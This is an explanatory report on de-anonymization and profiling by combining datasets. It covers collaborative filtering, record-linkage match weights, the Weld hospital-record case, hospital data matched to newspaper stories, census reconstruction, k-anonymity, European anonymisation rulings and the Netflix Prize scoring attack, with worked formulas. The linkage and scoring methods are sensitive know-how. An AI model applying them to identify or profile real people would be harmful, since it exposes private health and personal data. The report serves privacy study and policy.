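# Identifying and profiling people by combining datasets: collaborative-filtering attacks on privacy and how reliable they are

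## What it takes to identify or describe one person from combined data

Organisations that publish, share or sell data about people usually remove the names first. Each record still describes one person, though, and a few ordinary facts can together single it out among millions, even when none of them identifies anyone alone. Re-identification means attaching a real identity to such a record. Attribute inference means estimating a fact the person never supplied, such as their political views, and often requires no name.

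*Robust de-anonymization of large sparse datasets* (Narayanan and Shmatikov, 2019) traces the idea of matching records about the same person across datasets back at least sixty years, to researchers who wanted to link birth and marriage records. Narayanan and Shmatikov, who are known for matching Netflix ratings to public film reviews, say the data has changed since then. Early work relied on demographic details because databases held little else. A modern file of films watched or places visited may hold hundreds or thousands of observations per person, and blurring a few columns does little to protect a record that long.

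### Linking, inferring and predicting

Three different operations go by the name of privacy attack, and they fail in different ways.

Record linkage means deciding which records in two datasets belong to the same person. The attacker has a copy of the records, with or without names, and auxiliary information from elsewhere, such as six films a colleague mentioned and roughly when she saw them. If only one record fits, it is probably hers, and the attacker can read everything else in it.

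An attacker can infer a person's purchases from a site's public recommendations without access to the customer records. *You Might Also Like* (Calandrino, Kilzer and colleagues, 2011) describes attacks that use only what shopping and media sites show to everybody, such as lists of items that the same customers bought. When a customer buys something new, the site treats it as slightly more similar to everything else that customer has bought. An attacker who knows some of the target's earlier purchases can watch the lists for those items and, if the same book rises in several of them at once, infer that the target has just bought it.

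Prediction estimates what a person would choose, or what the person is like, from data about similar people. It is the only one of the three that uses collaborative filtering as its method. In inference from outputs, the attacker targets a site's collaborative filtering by working backwards from its results. Record linkage does not use collaborative filtering, although the ratings that companies collect for it are excellent data for linkage.

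The distinction between inference and prediction matters most when a target is unusual. Calandrino and colleagues point out that their inferences work better when nobody else in the database resembles the target, and not at all when the target is missing from it. Prediction can describe someone who has never been in the original data, provided that plenty of similar people have, but it does worst on unusual people. It also supports a weaker kind of conclusion, since a correct prediction that a man enjoys war films is not evidence that he watched one on a particular day.

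### How collaborative filtering works

Collaborative filtering predicts one person's choices from patterns in many people's choices. In this invented example, four people have rated films from 1 to 5, and Ana has not yet seen *Independence Day*.

| | Braveheart | Lethal Weapon | Independence Day | Sense and Sensibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | 4 | ? | 1 |
| Ben | 5 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| Carla | 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
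| Dev | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

The user-based method compares people's rows of ratings. *GroupLens* (Resnick, Iacovou and colleagues, 1994) describes such a system, built for internet discussion groups on the principle that people who agreed in the past will probably agree again. Across the three films that everyone has rated, Ana's scores correlate with Ben's at more than 0.99, with Dev's at about −0.84 and with Carla's at −1. Ben gave *Independence Day* a 5, while Dev and Carla, whose tastes are opposite to Ana's, each gave it a 1, so the method predicts that Ana's rating will be near 5.

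The item-based method compares columns. Sarwar, Karypis and colleagues (2001) proposed it in *Item-Based Collaborative Filtering Recommendation Algorithms* because searching millions of users for neighbours is slow, while relations between items change little and a site can compute them in advance. Among Ben, Carla and Dev, ratings of *Independence Day* correlate at 0.97 with those of *Braveheart* and at 0.94 with those of *Lethal Weapon*. Ana's predicted score for *Independence Day* is the average of her ratings for the other two films, weighted by those correlations: (0.97 × 5 + 0.94 × 4) / (0.97 + 0.94), or about 4.5.

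Matrix factorisation replaces the whole table with a few numbers per person and per film, and here one each is enough. The films get +1, +0.6, +1 and −1 from left to right, and Ana gets +2, Ben +1.5, Carla −2 and Dev −1.5. The predicted rating is the person's number multiplied by the film's, plus 3, the middle of the scale. Ana's predicted rating for *Independence Day* is 3 + 2 × 1 = 5, and the same rule reproduces fourteen of the fifteen known ratings to within half a star. Somebody looking at the films might call the hidden number "action versus costume drama", but the method doesn't need that label.

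In a real system the numbers come from the ratings themselves. Koren, Bell and Volinsky (2009), in *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems*, describe models with some 20 to 100 factors, in which each person *u* has a list of numbers *p*<sub>u</sub> and each item *i* a list *q*<sub>i</sub>. The computer looks for the lists that minimise

Σ (r<sub>ui</sub> − q<sub>i</sub>·p<sub>u</sub>)² + λ(‖q<sub>i</sub>‖² + ‖p<sub>u</sub>‖²),

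where the sum runs over the known ratings *r*<sub>ui</sub> only. The term with λ penalises large values, so that the model does not fit the quirks of the few known entries at the expense of the unknown ones. A common procedure goes through the ratings one at a time, computes the error of the current prediction, and nudges both lists in the direction that shrinks it.

Much of what such a model predicts has little to do with individual taste. In an example from Koren and colleagues, the average film gets 3.7 stars, *Titanic* gets 0.5 more than average, and Joe, a harsh critic, gives 0.3 less than average. Together these give an estimate of 3.9 stars without considering what sort of film Joe likes. An accurate prediction may therefore reveal little about the person.

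Two features of these systems also make records easier to link. The first is the consistent pseudonym. GroupLens let people rate under pseudonyms without losing accuracy, because its method depends only on knowing which ratings came from the same person. But a consistent pseudonym also keeps all of that person's ratings together in one long record. The second feature is sparsity. Sarwar and colleagues note that even active customers of a large shop may have bought well under 1% of its items, which makes neighbours hard to find and recommendations worse. The same sparsity helps someone trying to link records, because two customers will seldom share half a dozen obscure purchases by chance.

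### Thirty-three bits

Information theory can measure, in bits, how much a fact narrows down who someone might be. Each bit halves the number of candidates, and a fact that is true of a share *p* of the population supplies −log<sub>2</sub> *p* bits. Two to the power of 33 is about 8.6 billion, slightly more than the number of people alive, so 33 bits are in principle enough to single out one person.

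In a primer, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, calculates how many bits of identifying information different facts provide. A birthday without the year provides 8.5 bits, and living in Moscow provides 9.3. Living in the Beverly Hills postcode 90210 provides 18.2 bits, and living in a Louisville postcode that EFF put at only 452 residents provides 23.8. The Louisville postcode, a birthday and the person's sex add up to 33.3 bits. Since 32.6 bits were enough to single out one person in the world population of 2007, EFF concludes that these facts probably identify the person.

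If birthdays and sexes are evenly spread, each of the 452 residents shares both with 0.62 others on average, so "probably" here means that only about 54% of them have no double. The bare count of bits still leaves about one expected chance match. Leaving 99% of people without a double takes about 6.6 more bits, for a total of nearly 40 for the whole world.

Bits from different facts also add up only to the extent that the facts are independent. Learning that someone is a Capricorn provides 3.6 bits if nothing else is known about them, 1.6 bits if they are already known to have been born in December, and none if their exact birthday is known. Each new fact provides −log<sub>2</sub> of its probability given everything already known. Tastes overlap in the same way. Someone who watched the first season of *The Office* has very likely watched the second, so learning that they watched the second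 adds little.

*33 Bits of Nonsense* (2011), from the Washington technology-policy think tank ITIF, responds to the slogan that "33 bits identify anyone". It accepts the arithmetic but objects to the conclusion that all information is therefore personally identifying. Recognising a record as one seen before is different from knowing that it is Bob's, which requires a second source where the same facts appear next to his name. This is correct, so uniqueness, the share of people whose known data points match no other record, sets an upper limit on re-identification but does not measure it. How much this protects people depends on how hard the second source is to find, and Narayanan and Shmatikov think that designers of privacy protections often underestimate how much of this material is public.

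### Match weights

A simple count of bits does not account for errors in real records. The method for dealing with these errors comes from public health. Newcombe, Kennedy and colleagues (1959) wanted to follow families through official files to study hereditary disease and, later, the effects of low-level radiation. In *Automatic Linkage of Vital Records*, they tried to match 34,138 births registered in British Columbia in 1955 to the parents' marriages, searching 114,471 marriages from the preceding decade. Spellings, initials and birthplaces disagreed in about one in ten pairs of records that belonged to the same couple.

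Their computer first reduced surnames to a phonetic code, so that common misspellings would still match, and compared only births and marriages that shared both the husband's code and the wife's. Using both surnames narrowed the search greatly. More than half of the brides' coded surnames occurred between 64 and 1,024 times per 100,000, but nearly 80% of the husband-and-wife combinations occurred only once in the file. For each pair of records that shared both codes, the computer then added up evidence from names, initials, birthplaces and ages. It gave little weight to agreement that both spouses came from British Columbia, and much more to rarer matches, such as one spouse from Switzerland and the other from New Zealand.

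Ten years later, Fellegi and Sunter (1969), two statisticians at Canada's Dominion Bureau of Statistics, formalized this in *A Theory for Record Linkage*. They define two probabilities for each result of a comparison. *m* is how often the result occurs among pairs of records that belong together, and *u* is how often it occurs among pairs that do not. The weight of the result is log(*m*/*u*).

If surnames agree in 95% of pairs of records for the same person and in 0.1% of pairs for different people, agreement adds log<sub>2</sub>(0.95/0.001) = log<sub>2</sub>(950), or about 9.9 bits, in favour of a match. Disagreement gives log<sub>2</sub>(0.05/0.999), or about 4.3 bits against, and a missing surname counts as zero. The 0.1% is an average over all surnames, so agreement on a rare surname counts for more than agreement on a common one. When errors are negligible, the weight for agreement on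 a particular surname reduces to the −log<sub>2</sub> *p* of the previous section.

The probability of a match depends on the starting odds as well as the surname's weight of 9.9 bits. The online tutorial *intro to probabilistic linkage* starts the calculation from the probability that two records drawn at random are a match. If one record in a file of 10,000 is the right one, the starting odds are 1 to 9,999, or −13.3 bits. Agreement on the surname adds 9.9 bits, which gives −3.4 bits, a probability of about 9%. If the birthday also agrees, as it does in 95% of true pairs and one false pair in 365, that adds 8.4 bits and raises the probability to 97%.

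The Fellegi–Sunter rule sorts pairs of records by total weight and cuts the list at two thresholds. Pairs above the upper threshold are links, pairs below the lower one are non-links, and those in between go to a human clerk as possible links. Fellegi and Sunter proved that, for any two attainable error rates, no other rule leaves fewer pairs undecided. The model is still commonly used. According to *Analysis of Linked Files* (2024), setting the thresholds remains a matter of judgement, and analysts often set them by inspecting pairs by hand.

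Adding the weights assumes that the comparisons are independent within the true pairs and within the false pairs. Names violate this assumption. Resnick (2017), in *The Estimation of Match Validity under the Fellegi-Sunter Paradigm*, observes that two strangers with the same first name are more likely than other strangers to share a surname, because both kinds of name vary by ethnicity. If sharing a first name makes a chance agreement on surname four times as likely, the sum overstates the evidence by two bits, and therefore the odds by a factor of four. Fellegi and Sunter knew of the problem and believed that linkage would still work where the files hold enough identifying detail. They may well be right about which pairs rank highest, but that is no reason to trust the probabilities calculated for those pairs.

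### Precision, recall and absent targets

Recall is the share of people who could be found whom the attacker correctly identifies. Precision is the share of the attacker's guesses that are correct. Each wrong guess is a false match, which links records of different people. An attacker can usually trade one measure for the other. Guessing only when the evidence is very strong raises precision and lowers recall. Calandrino and colleagues measure the same trade-off, using "accuracy" for precision and "yield" for the number of inferences, right or wrong.

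Both measures require independent knowledge of the right answer, called ground truth. Newcombe and colleagues checked the original registration forms and compared full Christian names wherever the computed odds for or against a match were less than about 1,000 to 1. They estimated that their procedure found 98.3% of the true links and that 0.7% of its links were spurious. They also warned that spurious links would increase in direct proportion to the size of the marriage file, because each added record is another chance for a coincidental match.

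The target must also be in the dataset being searched, a condition that published figures often don't emphasize. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) used language models to match accounts on the forum Hacker News to LinkedIn profiles, with 45.1% recall at 99% precision. Every account in that test had a true match among the candidates. The researchers call this a best-case scenario and vary this condition in a separate analysis.

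The effect is easy to compute. Let π be the share of targets who are present, *R* the recall, and *f* the false-alarm rate, meaning the share of absent targets for whom the attacker names somebody anyway. Leaving aside wrong guesses about people who are present,

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)f).

Take an invented attack with 45% recall and a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, and let it loose on 10,000 targets.

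| Share of targets present | Correct matches | False matches | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 2,250 | 25 | 99% |
| 1 in 10 | 450 | 45 | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | 45 | 49.5 | 48% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.5 | 50 | 8% |

The attack is equally capable in every row. Lermen and colleagues argue that a well-calibrated attacker should make no more wrong guesses on ordinary profiles than on test profiles, and that a low false-alarm rate should therefore carry over to real use. Even if it does, precision will not carry over unless the share of targets who are present in the data stays the same.

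Conventional record linkage has a related problem. *Bayesian Estimation of Bipartite Matchings for Record Linkage* (2016) tested a common version of the Fellegi–Sunter method on pairs of files with varying overlap. The method performed excellently when the files had many people in common, but produced a large proportion of false matches when they had few. Part of the problem was estimation, because there were too few true pairs for the model to identify which cluster of comparisons represented them. An attacker with perfectly estimated weights would avoid that problem, but would still need a much lower false-alarm rate when few targets are present. To keep 99% precision when one target in a hundred is present, the hypothetical attack would have to cut its false alarms from one in 200 absent targets to about one in 22,000.

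## Hospital and census records: linking by birth date, sex and address

In the mid-1990s the Group Insurance Commission, which arranges health insurance for state employees in Massachusetts, released a file of their hospital records to researchers. It had removed the names and addresses, but each record still contained the patient's date of birth, sex and five-digit ZIP code. Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student in computer science at MIT, tested whether those three facts were enough to find a particular person.

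Sweeney chose William Weld, the governor of Massachusetts, whose date of birth and Cambridge address were public. She bought the city's voter list for $20, which gave her the names, addresses, birth dates and sexes of 54,805 people. *Only You, Your Doctor, and Many Others May Know* recounts that Weld's birth date, sex and ZIP code appeared together only once in the voter list and once in the medical file, so she could attach his name to the record. She didn't need match weights because every field agreed exactly.

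### How many people have a combination to themselves

About 29,000 possible birth dates, two sexes and 33,000 postcodes make some 1.9 billion combinations, or more than five for each of about 340 million Americans. If people were distributed among these combinations at random, about 84% would be the only person with their combination, and the rest would share one by chance. The actual figure is lower because most people live in postcodes with far more residents than the average of about 10,000, and some postcodes are full of people of the same age.

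For a single ZIP code, Sweeney originally multiplied 365 days by two sexes and 78 years of life to get 56,940 combinations, and compared this with about 25,000 residents. Even with more than twice as many combinations as residents, only about 64% of the residents would be unique if birth dates were random.

Estimates for the whole country still differ. In *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely* (2000), Sweeney used the 1990 census to estimate that 87% of Americans were probably unique. In 2006, Philippe Golle, a computer scientist at the Palo Alto Research Center, put the figure at 63% using the 2000 census. The ten years between the censuses don't explain the gap, since Golle's method gives 61% for 1990.

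Most of it comes from how the two of them turned census counts into uniqueness. The public tables show how many people of a given age and sex live in a postcode, but not their birthdays. Sweeney compared the number of people in each age band with the number of available combinations. If the combinations were at least as numerous as the people, she counted everyone in the band as probably unique, and otherwise no one. Golle calculated how many people would have no double if birthdays fell at random. In a group of *n* people of the same sex, birth year and postcode, each person's chance of being unique is

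(364/365)<sup>n−1</sup>.

Barth-Jones (2012), in *The "Re-identification" of Governor William Weld's Medical Information*, applies this formula to Weld's ZIP code, 02138, where the 2000 census counted 174 men aged 50. About 62% of them would be unique. An all-or-nothing rule would count all 174 as unique, because there are fewer of them than days in a year. The ZIP code also has many students, and only about 6% of its roughly one thousand 20-year-old men would be unique. Golle's figure is therefore the more reliable of the two, and it is still a majority of the population.

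### The people missing from the voter list

A man who is unique on a voter list may share his birth date and ZIP code with another man who never registered to vote, and the hospital record may belong to that other man. Barth-Jones, an epidemiologist at Columbia University, estimates that Cambridge had about 99,000 residents at the time, so the voter list covered only 55% of them. He puts the number of men of Weld's age in his ZIP code at 150 to 175 and calculates a 62% to 66% chance that none of the others shared Weld's birthday. He concludes that the voter list alone gave little confidence that the record was Weld's.

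Those percentages are too low. They are calculated as if any man of Weld's age could have shared his birth date, but Sweeney had already found that no other registered man in the ZIP code did. Only an unregistered man could have shared it. Barth-Jones himself estimated that about 35% of the city's adults were missing from the voter list, or about 61 of the 174 men. The probability that none of the 61 had Weld's birthday is (364/365)<sup>61</sup>, or about 85%, and even if one of them did, the record might still have been Weld's.

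Barth-Jones is more convincing when he says that Weld was an unusual target. In May 1996 the governor collapsed at a graduation ceremony in front of television cameras. Newspapers reported his hospital, his tests, his discharge the next day and his diagnosis of influenza. Anyone with the file could check a candidate record against these reports, and Barth-Jones argues that the voter list was unnecessary. An attacker would seldom have such details about an ordinary patient or know whether that patient was in the file.

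The case nevertheless influenced American law, as officials drafting the privacy rule under HIPAA, the federal health-information statute, cited Sweeney's Cambridge work. Under the rule's Safe Harbor standard, a hospital that shares records may give only the year of a patient's birth and the first three digits of the ZIP code, and it may give those digits only if the area they cover has more than 20,000 residents. In 2007 Sweeney told a federal advisory committee that about 0.04% of Americans would still have a unique combination of sex, birth year and three-digit ZIP code.

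In a 2011 federal test of the rule, as Barth-Jones describes it, a team of statisticians took about 15,000 hospital records that met the standard, bought commercial data with names, and tried to link the two. The hospital system checked the suspected matches against its own files and confirmed two, which seemed to show that the rule worked. Sweeney objects that the team only repeated her Weld method on data that officials had redacted to defeat it. An attacker who knows something other than a birth date would search differently.

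### Matching newspaper stories to hospital stays

Sweeney tried such a search in Washington State. HIPAA does not bind the states that collect hospital data, and Washington charged $50 for a file of all 648,384 hospital stays in 2011. Each record gave the patient's sex, ZIP code and age in months, along with the hospital, the month of discharge and the diagnoses.

Sweeney collected newspaper stories from that year about people in hospital, most of them after road accidents or assaults. For each person, she looked up a date of birth and ZIP codes in an online public-records service and translated the reported injury into diagnosis codes. A program then searched for hospital records that fitted everything known about the person. If it found none, it dropped one or two details and searched again. She counted a match only when exactly one record fitted.

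Of the 81 people in the stories, 35 matched exactly one record (the 43% cited in later studies), 21 matched two or more, and 25 matched none. Ten of the 35 records also contained information, such as venereal disease or drug dependency, that the newspapers had not printed and the patients might well have wanted to keep private.

A journalist received the 35 matches, picked 14 to follow up and reached eight of the patients, all of whom confirmed that the record was theirs. Sweeney's summary overstates this check by saying that an independent party verified all the matches. Eight confirmations out of eight are good evidence that most of the matches were right. But if only 69% had been right, a random sample of eight would still contain no errors about one time in twenty, and the journalist did not choose his cases at random.

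Some states believed that patients in Washington's data could be identified only because the data gave ages in months. Yoo, Thaler and colleagues, in *Risks to Patient Privacy*, therefore tried the same matching in Maine and Vermont, which published coarser data. They report unique matches for 69 of 244 people in Maine (28%) and 16 of 47 in Vermont (34%). Their breakdown for Maine adds up to only 61, which would be 25%. They did not contact any patients, and assumed that their matches would be about as accurate as Washington's.

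Their intermediate figures give reason to doubt this. In Maine they first matched on age, sex, town, hospital and quarter of the year, and 47 people fitted exactly one record. Only 26 of those matches held up when they compared the records with the reported injuries and other details, so 45% of the unique matches were rejected. Many of the people in the stories had probably never been in the file, because it covered only admitted patients, and newspapers also report on people who are taken to hospital by ambulance but sent home without being admitted. A search for such a person can still find exactly one record, which belongs to a stranger of the same age from the same town.

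Vermont's file shows how much a diagnosis can reveal. The state published only age groups and groups of ZIP codes, and fewer than 2% of its records were unique on these together with sex, hospital and quarter. Yoo and colleagues still singled out a third of the people they looked for, because few patients of a given age group arrive at a given hospital with the injuries described in the newspaper. When they reduced both files to the Safe Harbor standard, they still matched eight people in Maine (3%) and five in Vermont (11%). Sweeney's figure of 0.04% was based only on birth year, sex and area, whereas Safe Harbor also leaves diagnoses in the records.

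### Rebuilding people from census tables

A statistical office may publish only totals instead of individual records. For its 2010 census, the US Census Bureau released billions of statistics, many of them for single blocks with a handful of residents. It later tested whether publishing only totals had protected the people counted.

Each published total limits what the underlying records can be. Suppose a block has three residents. One table lists a man of 34, a woman of 34 and a woman of 71. Another shows that the man is white and that one of the women is white and the other Asian. A third shows that the only resident over 65 is Asian. The only three people who fit all the tables are a white man of 34, a white woman of 34 and an Asian woman of 71. The Bureau's staff made deductions like this by computer for the whole country, and reconstructed a record of block, sex, age, race and ethnicity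 for each of 309 million people.

John Abowd, then the Bureau's chief scientist, set out the results in a 2021 court declaration. The reconstructed records agreed with the confidential ones on all five items for 46% of the population, or 71% if an age could be off by a year. The staff then linked the reconstructed records by block, age and sex to commercial files that contained names and addresses. This produced 138 million apparent matches, or 45% of the population. When they checked these against the real census responses, they confirmed 52 million, or 17% of the population. About 38% of the apparent matches were therefore correct, but an outsider without the confidential file could not have told which ones. Abowd added that with better outside data an attacker might correctly identify as many as 179 million people.

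Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper, population researchers at the University of Minnesota, objected that the experiment had no control group. In *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment* (2022), they simulated census blocks and invented residents with random ages and sexes. About 53% of the invented people matched somebody on their block in age and sex, because a block with many residents contains most of the common combinations. When they also gave everyone the most common race and ethnicity on the block, about 41% matched on all four characteristics, compared with 46% in the Bureau's reconstruction.

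The Bureau responded by examining people whom an attacker could not get right by guessing. In *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* (2025), Abowd and colleagues report that in 70% of blocks, home to 97 million people, an attacker can verify from the published tables alone that the reconstruction is perfect. In those blocks, they identified 3.4 million people who were unique on their block and whose race or ethnicity differed from the most common one there, so guessing the most common one would always be wrong. The attack inferred these people's race and ethnicity with 95% accuracy.

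Ruggles and Van Riper showed that the 46% was poor evidence of a threat, since guessing did nearly as well. That criticism doesn't apply to the later result, but it concerns only about 1% of the population, and the attacker learns only the race and ethnicity of someone whose name, address, age and sex he already knows. For the 2020 census, the Bureau had meanwhile adopted differential privacy, which adds calibrated random noise to published statistics.

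### k-anonymity and its limits

Sweeney's own remedy for attacks like the one on Weld, which she developed with the computer scientist Pierangela Samarati, is k-anonymity. The publisher first decides which columns an attacker could know from elsewhere, such as age, sex and postcode. These are the quasi-identifiers. The publisher then blurs or deletes values until every combination of quasi-identifiers that occurs in the file occurs in at least *k* records. This invented file is 3-anonymous:

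| Birth years | Sex | ZIP code | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1940–49 | F | 021xx | Breast cancer |
| 1940–49 | F | 021xx | Breast cancer |
| 1940–49 | F | 021xx | Breast cancer |
| 1950–59 | M | 021xx | Fracture |
| 1950–59 | M | 021xx | Fracture |
| 1950–59 | M | 021xx | Depression |

A neighbour who knows that a woman born in 1944 is in the file can learn that she has breast cancer without knowing which record is hers, because all three women have it. *An expert consensus on identification likelihood in NeuroImaging data* (Pernet, Arvaneh and colleagues, 2026) calls this a homogeneity attack. Background knowledge can also reveal a diagnosis. A colleague who knows that one of the men has never broken a bone can infer that he has depression. A stricter rule called l-diversity requires several different diagnoses in each group, which prevents the first inference but not always the second.

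Choosing the quasi-identifiers is a more fundamental problem. Even if a publisher treats diagnosis as sensitive but not identifying, a diagnosis can still identify a patient whose accident was in the newspaper. Treating every column as identifying avoids this mistake, but the publisher then has to blur all of them. Twenty independent yes-or-no facts, each true of half the population, make about a million combinations, so a file of a million patients would average one person per combination. To get five people into every group, the publisher would have to discard much of the file's useful detail. Barth-Jones argues that k-anonymity can distort the relationships between variables even in ordinary medical data, often without researchers noticing.

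K-anonymity also doesn't guarantee privacy when files are combined. Suppose a patient appears in two hospitals' 3-anonymous releases. If the groups matching her in the two releases have only one diagnosis in common, an attacker who knows she visited both hospitals can probably infer that it is hers.

### What European law counts as anonymous

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to information about people whom anyone could identify by "means reasonably likely to be used". It does not prescribe a value of *k* or any other technique. According to draft guidelines from the EDPB (2026), the board of European data protection authorities, the means of identification may include some that an organisation could reach only through a third party. The same file may also be anonymous for one organisation and personal data for another.

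The risk of identification must be insignificant but need not be zero, according to *Anonymisation Key Takeaways from the EDPBs Draft Guidelines* (2026), a summary by the law firm Van Bael & Bellis. The risk may be insignificant, for example, because identification would take disproportionate time, cost or effort. A legal ban on identifying people can also be enough, but a ban in a contract carries less weight.

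William Fry's *The EDPB's Anonymisation Standard* lists the board's three criteria for anonymous data: no record should be unique within the dataset, none should be linkable with high likelihood to the same person's record elsewhere, and nobody should be able to draw a specific and meaningful inference from the data. If a dataset fails one of these, its holder must examine whether the failure would let someone identify a person in practice. Failing does not automatically make the data personal. PPC Land's *EDPB replaces 2014 anonymity test with 3 part framework for ad data* describes the board's example of a failure, in which five patient records each have a unique combination of sex, birth date, postcode and diagnosis. This closely resembles the Weld case.

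On 23 September 2026 Italy's data protection authority fined the Italian arm of IQVIA, a health-data company, €7 million over records of about one million patients of 800 family doctors. Rijo (2026) reports in *Italy fines IQVIA €7M over health data of 1M patients* that IQVIA paid for an add-on to the doctors' practice software that extracted the records and sent them off, and in return the doctors got the software free. IQVIA used the resulting database for studies that drug companies requested, and maintained that the data was anonymous.

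The authority disagreed, and the official summary, EDPB's *Italian DPA fines IQVIA EUR 7 000 000 for unlawful processing* (2026), gives its reasons. Each patient had a persistent code, so anyone with the database could follow the same person over the years. The records also included year of birth, sex, location data, diagnoses, symptoms, prescriptions, examinations and vaccinations. The authority found that this combination made it possible to single out patients and potentially to re-identify them with reasonably available means. The database also contained directly identifying information on about 3,370 patients, who could be identified without any linkage.

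If IQVIA wants to keep using the data, it has 120 days to find a proper legal basis, inform the patients and assess the risks. Alternatively, the doctors themselves must anonymise the records under safeguards the authority specifies. The company has reserved the right to appeal, according to Quotidiano Sanità's *La replica di Iqvia* (2026).

France's regulator, CNIL, had reached a similar conclusion in May. CNIL's *Health data* describes a €5 million fine on IQVIA's French arm over data on tens of millions of people. IQVIA had argued that its data was anonymous, citing a 2025 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice. According to the law firm Charles Russell Speechlys, CNIL rejected this argument because each patient had a unique code, the records were rich in detail, and they could be combined with public data.

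These findings describe what somebody could do with the data, and they have no error rate like the one the Census Bureau measured. The persistent code is still a reasonable concern, because it joins a patient's visits into one long record, as a consistent pseudonym does with film ratings. The Maine hospital file had no such code, so Yoo and colleagues had to identify each stay separately.

### Brain scans that are unique but hard to name

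Researchers who share brain scans face the same legal question, and many of them think their data is safer than its uniqueness suggests. Pernet and colleagues, a group of 26 mostly from neuroimaging, rated 34 types of data from 1 to 5 for the likelihood of re-identification and, separately, for the likelihood of singling out. By singling out, they meant telling one individual's data from another's, including across datasets.

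Pernet and colleagues classed only raw structural MRI or CT scans as identifiable, because software can reconstruct the face from the scan and match it to photographs. They rated 13 types of data as low in likelihood on both scales and called the other 20 distinctive. For example, a table of how strongly activity in different brain regions rises and falls together scored 4 for singling out but only 2 for re-identification. Researchers can recognise the same person's brain in two studies, but hardly any public collections of brain data include names that would let them look the person up. They conclude that between 38% and 67% of the types could be shared with minimal restriction, depending on how one treats the borderline cases.

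Even identifiable scans are harder to match to a person when there are more candidates. Pernet and colleagues cite an experiment with 182 participants in which commercial face-recognition software ranked the right photograph first for 92% to 98% of the faces reconstructed from MRI, though everyone's photograph was among the candidates. In another study, which used scans from which the researchers had removed the face, accuracy was 9.6% with 157 candidates, 0.8% with 6,500 and 0.03% with 865,000. The last figure is still about 260 times better than picking at random, so the scans contain some identifying information, but an attacker who relied on it would almost always pick the wrong person.

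A relative, an employer or a pharmacist may know some of what is in IQVIA's database, such as a patient's diagnoses and prescriptions, but almost nobody knows what a friend's brain connections look like. That protection depends on the current lack of public reference data, and Pernet and colleagues say the ratings may need periodic revision. The ratings are also judgements by people who mostly work with such data and have an interest in sharing it. They cover only the images, and only those of brains without visible abnormalities. Researchers usually publish scans together with the participants' ages, sexes and clinical details. Pernet and colleagues advise checking those details separately, because a combination of them can be unique even when the image reveals little.

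## The Netflix Prize ratings: finding one subscriber from a few films

On 2 October 2006 Netflix, which then rented out DVDs by post, offered a million dollars to the first team that could make its film recommendations 10% more accurate. To let the teams train their collaborative filtering, it published 100,480,507 ratings that 480,189 subscribers had entered between December 1999 and December 2005. Each rating came with its date, the film's title and a number in place of the subscriber's name. The file held no birth dates, sexes or ZIP codes, so nobody could search it the way Sweeney had searched the Massachusetts hospital records. But the average subscriber had rated about 209 films, and friends or colleagues might know what a few of them were.

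### Netflix's assurances

Netflix said on the contest's website that none of this information needed to stay private, because it had removed everything that identified customers, released less than a tenth of its data and altered some of what it released. It wrote that even customers who knew all their own ratings and dates "probably couldn't identify them reliably", and would learn nothing new anyway. Netflix overlooked what a colleague or manager who knew a few of a customer's films might learn.

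*Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets* (Narayanan and Shmatikov, 2008) examined these assurances. Netflix had about four million subscribers at the end of 2005, so it had published the ratings of almost one in eight. (Its "less than one-tenth" could still be true if the complete dataset included former subscribers.) Netflix had also told contestants, in a passage quoted in Wikipedia's *Netflix Prize*, that it had deleted some ratings, inserted others and changed some dates. Narayanan and Shmatikov asked acquaintances for their rating histories from the Netflix website and found two of these people in the file, something Netflix had thought even the subscribers themselves probably couldn't do. One had at most 1 of 306 ratings altered, and the other at most 5 of 229. The researchers couldn't tell how many dates Netflix had changed or how many ratings it had deleted.

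Altering the data more heavily would have protected people better, but it would also have weakened the correlations between films, which the contestants needed. Narayanan and Shmatikov conjecture, but didn't test, that enough noise to defeat their method would make the ratings useless for collaborative filtering.

### Scoring every record

The attack scores each of the 480,189 records on how well it fits what the attacker knows, and accepts the best match only if its score is well above the second best. An earlier attack on film ratings, by Frankowski and colleagues at the recommendation site MovieLens, relied on an average of 29 public ratings per person and could fail if people mentioned films they hadn't rated. Narayanan and Shmatikov wanted a method that worked with two to eight films and tolerated mistakes.

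For each film *i* that the attacker knows about, let ρ<sub>i</sub> be the number of stars and *d*<sub>i</sub> the date that the attacker believes the target gave it, and let ρ′<sub>i</sub> and *d*′<sub>i</sub> be the stars and date in the record under examination. The score is

Σ w<sub>i</sub> ( e<sup>−|ρ<sub>i</sub> − ρ′<sub>i</sub>| / 1.5</sup> + e<sup>−|d<sub>i</sub> − d′<sub>i</sub>| / 30</sup> ), where w<sub>i</sub> = 1 / log(number of subscribers who rated film *i*).

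An exact star match scores 1 before weighting, and a one-star difference scores 0.51. An exact date match also scores 1, and a date 30 days off scores 0.37. A film missing from the record adds nothing. The weight *w*<sub>i</sub> makes rare films count for more, because fewer people could have rated them by chance.

Both the preprint and the published version omit the minus sign and the absolute value from the two exponents. As printed, the formula would give 14.4 points to a record with one star for a film that the target gave five, and only 1 point to a record with the same rating as the target. The method only makes sense with the exponents as written here.

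In this invented example, the attacker thinks the target rated three films, but she never rated one of them, the blockbuster. The weights use base-10 logarithms, but any base would give the same result because changing it multiplies all scores by the same factor.

| Film | Raters | Weight | Record A (the target) | Record B | Record C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blockbuster | 100,000 | 0.20 | not rated | same stars, same day | same stars, 6 days off |
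| Lesser-known film | 1,000 | 0.33 | one star off, 10 days off | same stars, 6 days off | same stars, 10 days off |
| Obscure film | 100 | 0.50 | same stars, 6 days off | not rated | not rated |
| **Score** | | | **1.32** | **1.01** | **0.94** |

Record A gets 0.33 × (0.51 + 0.72) = 0.41 for the lesser-known film and 0.50 × (1 + 0.82) = 0.91 for the obscure one. Without the weights, record B would have scored higher, with 3.82 to A's 3.05.

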